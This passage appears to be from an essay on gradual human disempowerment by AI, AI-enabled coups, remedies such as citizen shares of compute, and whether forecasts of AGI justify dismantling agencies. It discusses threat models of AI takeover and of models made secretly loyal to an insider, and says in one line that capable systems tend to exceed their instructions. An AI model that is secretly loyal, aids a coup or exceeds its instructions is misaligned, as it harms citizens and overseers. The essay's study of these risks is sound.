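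Firms would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. Human approval slows decisions down, and employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules and income tax, which have few equivalents for AI. People may also stop learning skills because they expect AI to take over the work. A student who thinks AI will do all translation by the time she graduates has little reason to learn Japanese, and her university has little reason to teach it. If enough people stop learning languages, society will depend on AI translation even if it turns out worse than they expected.

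In the cultural part of the argument, ideas and customs compete as they spread from person to person. Some harm their followers, but those that ruined them tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others. AI can now write, recommend and answer, and may eventually make up much of the audience as well. An ideology could then spread without living believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign in "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. An unrelated model from another company would adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

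The Sydney example is weaker than it looks, because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it fascinating. The paper's comparison with Indigenous artists in North America is more telling. Many of them have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Human culture could also flourish while having hardly any effect on society's direction.

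Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service. Governments built schools partly to get skilled workers. A government that lived on the profits of AI would have less reason to build them. Its leaders would also find AI officials attractive, since a well-controlled AI does not take bribes, build a rival power base or refuse orders on principle. The public might welcome the change, because crime would probably fall and services would improve. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI what laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant.

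### How the losses spread

Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can carry harmful influence just as easily. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. A company that profited from replacing workers could do the same, and each concession it won would give it more money to spend on winning the next.

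Attempts to repair one system can increase the influence of another. If people live on government payments because they have lost their wages, the government gains economic power over them. If it regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect them, it gains power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the government, but also make it more susceptible to whatever AI had persuaded voters to believe.

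The paper doesn't estimate how strong any of these effects are, so it cannot show that they would happen faster than people could resist them. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and a wave of layoffs could lead them to vote for limits on automation. It therefore matters a great deal whether that resistance comes before the effects take hold. The software company and the employers in the payroll records described earlier still needed most of their workers in 2026, so those workers still had bargaining power.

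### Why aligning each AI would not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to describe how well a system gives people what they want, whether that system is an economy, a state or an AI. They argue that a society can drift away from its members' interests even if every AI in it pursues the goals its users set.

Workers could lose their income and most of their influence over government even if every AI obeyed its user and told the truth. For example, the managers of ten competing supermarket chains might all want to keep their staff. Each asks an AI how to stay in business, and it correctly advises her to automate because her rivals are doing so. She then asks it to oppose a new tax on automation, and it does this well. A minister asks his AI how to pay for hospitals, and it correctly tells him that he must keep the AI companies from moving abroad. The former shop workers also get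 honest advice from AI about finding work, but the jobs they are looking for no longer exist.

Aligned AI might also help people escape the trap. If all ten managers wanted to keep their staff, their AIs could negotiate an agreement not to automate, provided competition law allowed it. Kulveit and colleagues include better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining among their proposals. Such tools work best when everybody loses from the outcome, but the owners of AI gain from this one, so they would have no reason to sign an agreement to prevent it.

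### Who pays for the government

The US federal government depends on taxing work for most of its revenue. The Congressional Budget Office counted about 4.9 trillion dollars of federal revenue in the 2024 financial year. About 1.7 trillion came from payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages. Another 2.4 trillion came from individual income tax, which falls mostly on wages but also on investments. Corporate tax brought in only about 0.5 trillion.

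A simplified example shows what a fall in the labour share would do. Suppose a country taxes income from work at 30 per cent and income from owning things at 15 per cent. The figures below are percentages of national income, except in the last row.

| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 10%, same tax rates | Labour share 10%, higher tax on owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from work | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Tax from ownership | 6 | 13.5 | 21 |
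| Total revenue | 24 | 16.5 | 24 |
| Part of revenue that comes from work | 75% | 18% | 12.5% |

Tax from work falls to a sixth of its former share of national income, but the government can replace the lost revenue by raising the tax on owners from 15 to about 23 per cent. If national income grew sixfold, tax from work would still bring in as much money as before.

The political change is harder to reverse. A government that ruins its workers' health or education loses most of its revenue in the first column, but would lose at most an eighth of it in the last. In that case, it would worry much more about a few AI companies that could threaten to leave.

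### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their people's work. *Politics of the resource curse* traces the modern idea of a "rentier state" to 1970s research on the Middle East. One later definition adds that the money comes from abroad and goes directly to the state, and that only a few people help produce it. Many economists and political scientists think such countries suffer from a "resource curse", in which they grow more slowly and have higher poverty rates than countries with more varied economies.

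Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in profits or taxes and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Silicon Valley companies, for example, gave programmers free meals and laundry because they badly wanted programmers. Once AI does the work, Drago and Laine expect that looking after people will no longer bring a return. They use this to answer the hope that people will keep jobs where customers want a human. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers has no financial reason to fund the schools.

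They expect AI to be worse for people than oil in some ways. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler of an oil state has some reason to prepare his people for other work. He also needs people to staff his army and offices, but AI might do those jobs too.

Drago and Laine's own figures, however, show that the source of a government's revenue does little by itself to determine how well people live. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Norway has one of the world's most generous welfare states, while 73.5 per cent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine also quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995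 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what each ruler thought he had to do to stay in power. If rulers are generous because they fear revolt, AI that can detect and suppress a revolt removes their reason for generosity, which makes AI-rich governments less likely to imitate Oman.

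Norway is a more hopeful case because it was already a democracy when it found oil. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, supports this explanation with a mathematical model in which leaders who faced no institutional limits before the resource money arrived have little incentive to accept any afterwards. Countries that already restrain their leaders are much less vulnerable. If the same holds for AI, it would be especially important for a country to have working courts and elections before AI provides most of its revenue.

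The evidence for a resource curse is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that earlier studies had compared oil-rich countries with others that differed from them in many ways besides oil. They followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to collect the profits themselves. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect on democracy depends less on whether a country has oil wealth than on whether that wealth goes straight to its rulers.

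By that standard, AI today looks less dangerous than oil, because private companies earn the money and governments have to tax them. But this gives the companies a great deal of power. And no oil state has tested whether democracy would survive if the state needed nobody. Democracy in Norway has survived a large income that owes little to most people's work, but about 70 per cent of the government's revenue still comes from other sources, and the government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

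### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Rulers have always had to worry that their own soldiers and police might not obey. Kulveit and colleagues describe two limits this puts on a government. It cannot treat the population too badly if its soldiers come from that population, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse a particular order, as some of the 400 housing officials in the earlier example probably would.

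Refusal is more effective when a task needs many people. Suppose that a plot to seize power needs 500 people, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot stays secret is about 0.7 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real plotters do not decide independently, since they watch what their colleagues do, and a frightened unit may obey or desert as a whole. Even so, a plot that needs fewer people will usually be easier to hide.

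Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. They worry about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems that an insider has made secretly loyal to himself, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. They want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to check for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the best AI.

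Law-following AI, described earlier, could refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. But a ruler may be able to choose which AI he buys or order its retraining, whereas a soldier's conscience does not come from him. This check would therefore depend on somebody else controlling the model. For now, the most capable systems tend to exceed their instructions, which should also make anyone plotting a coup nervous, though it would be foolish to rely on faulty software to prevent one.

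### Was democracy a product of industry?

Other writers made a similar argument before language models were widely used. Garfinkel (2021) suggested in *Is democracy a fad?* that democracy may owe its success to economic conditions that automation would end. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Other trends that lasted about two centuries have reversed, including the witch-hunts of early modern Europe and the democracies of ancient Greece.

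*Is democracy a fad?* uses the work of Acemoglu and Robinson to explain the recent rise of democracy. Elites resist democracy because it means giving up power and accepting policies that ordinary people want. In a farming society, ordinary people often want the elite's land, which a new government can easily divide up. A car factory is harder to divide without damaging it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also benefit from some redistribution, such as free schools, because they need educated workers. Meanwhile, ordinary people became more dangerous to ignore because they lived close together in cities, they could stop production by striking, and governments needed them for mass armies.

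Under full automation, strikes and refusal to serve in the army would lose their force, and machines might suppress protests. Elites would have more to fear from voters, because a large class living on welfare payments might demand a great deal, and nobody could claim that the rich had earned their wealth by working. Educating ordinary people would no longer make elites richer.

Garfinkel admits that such theories are very hard to confirm, and that this one leaves out culture and fails to explain many historical cases. He estimated an 80% chance that substantially fewer people will live in democracies in a thousand years. A commenter doubted this estimate, pointing out that the essay gave no statistics on how often two-century trends reverse, and suggested staying closer to 50% until somebody had looked into it. Garfinkel replied that he would welcome a database of such trends.

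Granting democracy also differs from keeping it. The theory explains why elites gave in when crowds demanded the vote. To end democracy after full automation, an elite would have to organise to take the vote away from people who already had it, against the judges, rivals and voters who objected. Automation makes such an attempt more likely to succeed, but does not mean anyone will try.

### Rights that outlast economic need

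Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence that people can keep their power after others stop needing their work. In rich democracies, most retired people do no paid work and nobody expects them to fight, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. Pensioners vote and own property, and courts protect their rights to do both. Drago and Laine allow for this, since they count the power to remove a government as well as the power to enrich it.

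Pensioners, however, live among people whose work is still needed. Today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and the officials who pay pensions and the judges who enforce the law are working people with elderly parents. If no one's work were needed, everyone's rights would depend on machines and on whoever controlled them. The example of pensioners shows that a person can have power without being needed, but it leaves open whether a whole population could.

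Property has the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues cite Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek, who considered the possibility that people might become too weak to defend their property rights in competition with AI. They also point to the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, though, which is some comfort if the main fear is poverty rather than a loss of influence.

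Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People suffer domination when somebody has illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they lose the ability to build good lives, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its say in how civilisation develops. He points out that one party can become more able to do things without anyone else becoming less able. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while her patients become healthier. So an increase in what AI can do does not prove that people will be able to do less.

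Bales argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment require very strong assumptions. The AI systems would have to be far more capable than people in relevant ways and pursue goals so large that they never had enough resources. Direct control of people would also require that people be useful or threatening enough to be worth controlling, yet too weak to resist, and that force work better than trade. He calls the existing arguments for such claims speculative.

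He discusses AI that seizes power and deliberately sets gradual disempowerment aside, so his conclusion doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario doesn't require AI with boundless ambitions. He mentions that many systems with modest goals might together take what people need, but doesn't explore that possibility. His distinctions are still useful for judging their argument. Relative disempowerment is mostly disenfranchisement, and people could live very comfortably under it. Absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. For that to happen gradually, machines would have to do nearly everything, people would have to lose the income they need to compete for land and energy, and governments and courts would have to be unable to protect them. Relative disempowerment is therefore considerably more likely than absolute disempowerment.

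A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* found it implausible that AI would improve until it could do every job and then stop, leaving a few owners safely in charge. He argued that an AI that could run the whole economy could also make weapons, and that developers would keep trying to build smarter AI. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI owners would rule permanently. But ordinary people would be no better off if he is right, because they would be subject to systems that even the owners could not control.

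### Cash, compute and shares

The most commonly suggested remedy is for the government to pay everyone an income. Paying for it may be the easy part. If national income is 80,000 dollars a person and the government sets aside 8 per cent of it, everyone gets 6,400 dollars a year. If AI makes the country five times as rich, the same share would come to 32,000 dollars. AI might also make medicine and teaching very cheap, so even a fairly selfish elite could provide both to everyone at little cost.

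Drago and Laine doubt that governments would pay to support people whose work is not needed, because a country that taxed its AI companies to do so might fall behind one that let them reinvest the money. The strength of this pressure depends on how far behind the country would fall, and an agreement between the leading countries would reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues raise a deeper worry, that people who live on a government payment have little to bargain with if the government decides to cut it.

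Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, a small example of income that doesn't depend on work. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he could do so. His successor won election promising to restore it in full. Alaskans' power to punish a politician for cutting the dividend came from their vote, not from the dividend itself.

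If the public owned the compute, the government would not have to bargain with AI companies over tax. But the country would also be closer to the classic rentier state, in which the money goes directly to the rulers, and Andersen and Ross's findings suggest that oil did most harm under that arrangement. A safer version would divide control. For example, each citizen could have a right to a fixed share of the country's compute, to use or rent out, and an independent trust could run the data centres, though somebody would still have to stop the government from taking over the trust.

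Widely held shares in AI companies would give people votes at shareholders' meetings and income that does not depend on a yearly budget. But their stake can be diluted. If a citizens' fund owned 20 per cent of the AI industry and the companies increased the number of shares by 10 per cent a year, selling all the new ones to other investors, the fund would own less than 8 per cent after ten years. Poor citizens might also sell their shares early if the rules let them. A company's own promise to share its profits is weaker still. OpenAI originally capped investors' profits and intended to distribute anything above the cap to the world, but Drago and Laine note that by April 2025 it was already changing its structure to remove the cap.

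AI that represents ordinary people could help to defend any of these arrangements. Kulveit and colleagues propose "AI delegates" that would advocate for a person's interests and keep pace with AI-run business, and Drago and Laine want developers to align AI with individual users. A delegate could notice the dilution of the citizens' fund long before the person it represents did, and organise a million others to object. Delegates would make people better informed and organised, which would help a lot while people still have votes or labour to withhold. If they had nothing left to withhold, those in power could ignore their delegates' arguments, however good.

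All these remedies therefore depend on somebody who can overrule the owners of AI and the government, and has a reason to do so for ordinary people. Acemoglu and Robinson encountered the same problem when they asked why 19th-century elites extended the vote instead of promising the poor money. They argued that the poor could threaten revolt only at certain moments, and everyone knew the elite might break its promise once the moment had passed. The vote was a more believable concession because it gave the poor a say in later decisions.

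If people expect to lose their bargaining power, they would do better to use it now to obtain lasting control than to settle for a generous income, because an income, like a promise from the elite, is easier to take back than a share in control, such as the vote. Even the vote lasted partly because taking it back would have risked strikes and revolt, and AI might remove that risk. Control would therefore have to be divided among several bodies, including courts that can freeze a company's assets, auditors who can inspect the AI that soldiers and officials use, and more than one group able to switch that AI off. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also think it is still possible to act, and the best reason to agree is that governments and companies cannot yet manage without people.

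## Whether expected replacement justifies disruption now

Premise 5 is that people are justified in breaking now whatever will soon be unnecessary. In the reasoning that Farrell reconstructs, this follows almost directly from the forecast. But an agency that will be useless in three years can still do useful work until then, so anyone who wants to break it today needs a further reason. Four such reasons deserve a serious answer: that existing institutions block the adoption of AI, that delay causes deaths that AI could prevent, that the change is inevitable, and that later AI can repair the damage.

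### Institutions that block AI

In his interview with Wiblin, Dean Ball lists the obstacles to using AI that he saw inside the US government: data privacy rules, slow procurement, and freedom of information laws that can turn an official's conversation with a chatbot into a public record. Young staffers get round this by using AI on their personal accounts. He also expects many professions to use regulation to protect their jobs, and points to laws that already block AI mental health services.

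*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example of a delay that probably led to more deaths. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If AI produced new treatments much faster, the same rule would delay many more of them.

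These are good reasons to change the rules, but disrupting the agency may leave the rules in place. Ball says that many federal agencies had cut staff but could not spend the savings on AI to do some of the work, because salaries and software came out of separate budgets. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest more direct remedies, such as waiving outdated restrictions, signing confidentiality agreements with AI companies and training officials now.

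Disruption can also turn people against AI. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* argues that DOGE helped polarise American opinion on AI, and mentions surveys in which the left is now more resistant to it than the right. If voters come to associate AI with lost services, the next government may adopt it later than slow-moving agencies would have without the disruption.

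### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. So if launching a superintelligence immediately carries a risk *x* of killing everybody, it still raises life expectancy as long as

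(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to a third.

Bostrom then considers the case where waiting makes the launch safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay under his formula is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is a little over nine years. In his more elaborate models, developers often do best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because they can learn most about its safety once they have built it.

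These calculations count only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everybody who might ever live, and estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose only a small fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

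In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. No one can directly set the date of superintelligence, and he lists many ways a clumsy attempt to slow AI down could backfire. Clumsy attempts to speed it up could also backfire.

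Neither of Bostrom's papers is about breaking agencies. To use the 2026 paper to justify doing so, somebody would have to show that the demolition would bring a successful superintelligence closer without making it more dangerous. Bostrom's figures imply that, when the risk is low, each living person loses roughly 34 expected years of life for each year of delay and 14 for each percentage point of risk. So a demolition that brought superintelligence forward by a year would shorten lives on average if it raised the risk of catastrophe by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Breaking an agency that tests AI could easily raise the risk that much. Bostrom notes that the value of safety tests depends partly on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A leading developer could pause before deployment without a regulator, but Bostrom expects such a pause to end once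 a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too, perhaps with some government encouragement.

### Inevitability

The best version of the argument from inevitability supports planning a closure, but not closing immediately. If a coal mine is certain to close, the miners may do better to leave while other employers are hiring than to wait for a sudden shutdown. Similarly, an early, orderly end might be kinder to an agency's staff and users than a late, chaotic one.

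The argument also conflicts with the complaint that institutions block AI. If an agency can delay AI for years, the timing is not inevitable, and if it can't, there is no need to disrupt it to let AI in. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid progress, but they don't think it is inevitable which kinds of AI come first, because that depends on what companies and governments choose to fund.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes the industry's present course look unavoidable, which discourages people from contesting it. The philosopher Karl Popper objected more generally to "moral futurism", his term for the idea that we ought to side with whatever is going to win. Correctly predicting that a side will win does not make that side right. Someone who correctly predicted a dictator's victory could still have had good reason to oppose him.

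### Repair by later AI

A superintelligence might design a better agency within hours, and a society it had made rich could afford to compensate everyone who suffered in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this reasoning. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, spending much more on searching by hand now has limited value.

People cannot leave every problem to later AI. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much, since people still have to agree. The balance of power may also change before the repair begins. If a small group used the disruption to take control of a country, it would also control the superintelligence that was supposed to undo the damage. The Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, which introduces a talk by the political theorist Danielle Allen, says that few people expect anyone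 to put the US government back together as it was, even if the will is there.

A worse flaw is that the promise of repair depends on the forecast being right. If AGI fails to arrive, there will be no superintelligence to rebuild the agency, so the promise would be useless when the public most needed the agency.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency provides services worth $40 million a year more than they cost. After year 3, an AI system will be able to replace it and increase that net benefit to $90 million a year. The government could dismantle the agency now so that nothing delays the switch when the AI is ready. For simplicity, assume that dismantling the agency has no direct cost and that a benefit counts the same whenever it comes.

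The public loses the agency's services for three years:

3 × 40 = 120

In return, it avoids any delay that the agency would have caused after year 3. Each year of delay avoided is worth the difference between the two systems:

90 − 40 = 50

Breaking the agency is therefore worthwhile only if it would otherwise have delayed the AI by more than 120 ÷ 50 = 2.4 years. If the agency would have given way after a year or two, leaving it alone until then is better.

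That calculation assumes that AGI is certain to arrive on time. Suppose instead that it has a probability of one half, and that otherwise it will not arrive within ten years. If it doesn't arrive, the public loses the agency's services for the whole decade, which is 400. The expected loss is then

½ × 120 + ½ × 400 = 260

The gain is largest if the agency would have kept AI out for all of the remaining seven years:

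½ × 7 × 50 = 175

Breaking the agency is a bad bet for a less confident forecaster, however obstructive the agency is. Whether it is a good bet for a more confident forecaster depends on how long the agency would have resisted.

| Years by which the agency would have delayed AI | Breaking it now pays if the probability of AGI exceeds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 7 | 63% |

A person who is 90 per cent sure that AGI will arrive within three years, and who faces an agency that would resist it for the rest of the decade, would therefore have a case for disrupting the agency now. The case is stronger if people can rebuild the agency. If it could be working again after five years, the expected loss at even odds would fall from 260 to 160, slightly less than the largest possible gain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the case depends on more than a forecast of AGI, including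 how long the agency would resist it and how quickly people could rebuild the agency.

### Declining to extend an institution

Ball holds a much milder view. He asks why a government should extend ageing institutions when AGI might make entirely new designs possible, but he does not conclude that it should tear them down. A government that took his advice might decline to renovate an office or sign a 15-year software contract, while its staff kept serving the public.

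The forecast does bear on decisions like these. Suppose a renovation costs 60 and would make the agency's services worth an extra 10 a year for ten years. If AI takes over after year 3, the renovation will have produced only 30, so the government loses 30. If AGI doesn't come, the government gains 40. At even odds, the renovation has an expected gain of 5, but if the probability of an AI takeover after year 3 is above about 57 per cent, it has an expected loss. A reasonable person could base this decision on the forecast, because a mistake either way would cost at most 40, whereas breaking the agency in error would cost 400.

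Ball also thinks that a person who imposes a bet about the future on millions of others needs to be much more certain than one who bets privately. He uses this argument mainly against regulating AI early, but it is at least as good an objection to dismantling institutions early.

### The value of finding out

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness while its future value is uncertain. If people preserve it, they can still develop it later, but they cannot undo development. Arrow and Fisher showed that this asymmetry gives preservation an extra value, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the loss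 is irreversible and people may learn more later.

The invented agency meets all three conditions, since everybody will know by the end of year 3 whether the AI works. The table shows the total benefit over ten years at even odds, assuming the agency would keep AI out for as long as it existed.

| Plan | If AGI arrives | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the agency now | 630 | 0 | 315 |
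| Keep it for ten years | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Break it after year 3 in any case | 750 | 120 | 435 |
| Break it after year 3 only if the AI works | 750 | 400 | 575 |

Waiting to see beats breaking the agency now by 260. Of this, 140 comes from deciding with better information, which is the difference between the last two rows. Waiting loses nothing even if AGI arrives, because the AI could not have taken over the agency's work any sooner. So the main argument for breaking the agency now is that it will be harder to remove in three years.

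It is reasonable to fear that a brief pause in AI development could become permanent. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anybody intending it. The people in charge postpone the launch each time the date arrives, and after some years their successors have their own reasons for delay. Officials who judge whether AI is ready to replace them have an even stronger motive to delay.

The government can deal with this by committing in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that people agree now on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that gradual change does not pass unnoticed. A legislature could similarly require an agency to hand over its work once, for example, an outside auditor had found that AI made fewer mistakes than the staff for 12 months in a row. The agency would then keep working until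 the replacement was ready, but could not block it indefinitely.

### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

An agency's files rarely contain everything that its staff know. In the 2000s, the United States needed to make more of a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, but it had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who had made the material in the 1980s had left. When engineers finally reconstructed the method, the results were poor. They eventually discovered that the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and that the modern process removed it. The original workers had not known this either, so even a complete set of their instructions would have left it out.

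A very capable AI might have solved the puzzle faster, but it would still have needed a sample or an experiment. Similarly, much of what a benefits office or a food inspectorate knows consists of habits that work for reasons nobody has written down. An AI can learn these habits by working alongside the staff, but not after the staff have left. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting good data on particular fields now, so that useful AI for them arrives sooner. An agency that is still running can supply such data. If breaking the agency in the example delayed its replacement by two years, the public would lose another 180.

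### Popper's case for small steps

Popper, who objected to moral futurism, also gave the classic argument against demolishing institutions to make room for better ones. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted piecemeal reform, which tackles one definite evil at a time, with utopian reform, which starts from a plan for the whole society. His main point was that every reform has unexpected effects, and reformers can learn from them more easily when they make few changes at once. If appeals double after a government changes only how it assesses disability claims, the new assessment method is the likely cause. But if the government had also replaced the payment system and the appeal tribunal that month, nobody could tell which change did the harm.

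Popper also thought large reforms lead governments to ignore complaints. So many people suffer at once that reformers have to dismiss most objections as a normal part of progress, including the ones that would have shown them their mistakes. Finally, he argued that people find it easier to agree that something is wrong than to agree on an ideal. Nearly everybody can see that a nine-month wait for a benefit is too long, even though hardly any of them agree on what the state should look like after AGI.

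Some changes cannot be made in small steps. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, all traffic had to switch at once. The country had prepared for four years, knew exactly what the new arrangement would be and had it ready on the day. A defender of disruption might say that AI also requires sudden change, because an AI system is not much use in an office where every rule assumes paper forms and human clerks. But Popper's argument is weaker against a sudden change prepared like Sweden's than against removing an institution before anyone knows what will replace it.

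### Institutions during the transition

The years just before AGI might be the worst time to have weakened institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and they illustrate the danger by compressing the last century in the same way. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

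In such a period, technology would advance faster while people still thought and acted at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of normal progress with everybody awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Governments would have to deal with new weapons, attempts to seize power and many persuasive falsehoods, some of them before any AI could help. An agency that watches for epidemics would then be worth far more than in an ordinary year. If the agency in the example were worth 80 a year instead of 40 during the three years of waiting, breaking it would lose 240. Even if AGI were certain, breaking the agency would be worthwhile only if keeping it would have delayed AI by at least 4.8 years.

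The same acceleration is the best evidence for critics of existing institutions, because a regulator that needs a month to hold a meeting couldn't respond in time to a crisis that lasts 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that today's institutions are too slow for what they expect. But they want to make officials faster and better informed before the transition begins, which depends on keeping the agencies in place.

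### Who bears the loss

In the example, the loss of 120 falls on people who need the agency in the next three years, while the gain goes to people who use its replacement later, who may not be the same people. An excellent AI in year 4 does not help a man who lost his home in year 1 because nobody processed his claim. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early superintelligence, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But many of them depend most on public agencies in the meantime, so they could easily lose more than they gain.

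Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, a test that comes from Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Suppose AGI is certain and breaking the agency avoids five years of delay. The winners then gain 250, so they could pay the losers 120 and keep 130. But the change passes the test even if they pay nothing, and the man who lost his home has little reason to care that somebody could have helped him. Some losses, such as death, also make it impossible to pay the person.

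A promise to pay later is also less reliable than it appears, because the people who become powerful during the transition may not feel bound by it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. The same is true within a country, so anyone who intends to compensate the losers should set the money aside before the disruption begins.

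Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient with heart disease decides for himself whether to accept the risk, but a government that breaks an agency, or a company that launches a superintelligence, imposes the risk on everyone, including healthy people who would have refused it. No government could change anything if it needed unanimous consent. A vote in the legislature that created the agency is a reasonable substitute, and a party that wins an election after promising to abolish the agency can fairly claim public support.

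But people can consent only to what they have been told. If voters supported cuts because they expected them to reduce wasteful spending, but the officials who made them privately relied on AGI arriving within two years, the voters did not agree to that bet. If the officials had explained the odds, voters might have accepted the bet, or they might have asked what would happen to them if the forecast was wrong.

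### When disruption would be justified

A government can close a harmful agency because of its record, whatever it expects from AI. The decision is also fairly easy when a replacement already works. If an AI system has handled the same cases as the staff for a year, including some unusual ones, and got better results, the government should hand over the work, though it would be wise to keep the records, a way to appeal and some experienced people it can call back.

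Breaking an agency before its replacement works is much harder to justify. The agency would have to be likely to block AI for years, no rule change could be able to prevent this, and AGI would have to be very likely to arrive soon. Someone else would have to cover the most urgent services in the meantime. The government would have to state its real reason, get the legislature's approval and set aside money for the people who lose out. Few agencies are likely to meet all these conditions, though a licensing board that mainly protects its own members from competition might.

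Keeping options open is sometimes a reason for disruption. Suppose a hospital authority is about to sign a contract that gives one group of doctors the exclusive right to read medical scans for 20 years. The AI that could replace them may not be ready, and may never be. Stopping the contract would still be right, because signing it would give up the chance to decide later, and the doctors can keep reading scans in the meantime.

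## How the expectation of AGI has been used in politics

In 2025 the US federal government lost more than a tenth of its civilian staff, when no AI system could do most of their work. Some people who supported the cuts thought this hardly mattered because AGI was coming. DOGE's actions are a useful starting point for judging whether that belief caused the cuts or only made them easier to accept.

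### What DOGE cut

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025. The order renamed the US Digital Service, an office that improved government technology, as the US DOGE Service. It also set up a temporary organisation inside the service, due to end on 4 July 2026, and required every agency to form a DOGE team. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, identified 206 people who held DOGE positions in the president's own offices (*DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities*, 2026). That figure excludes people who worked only inside agencies.

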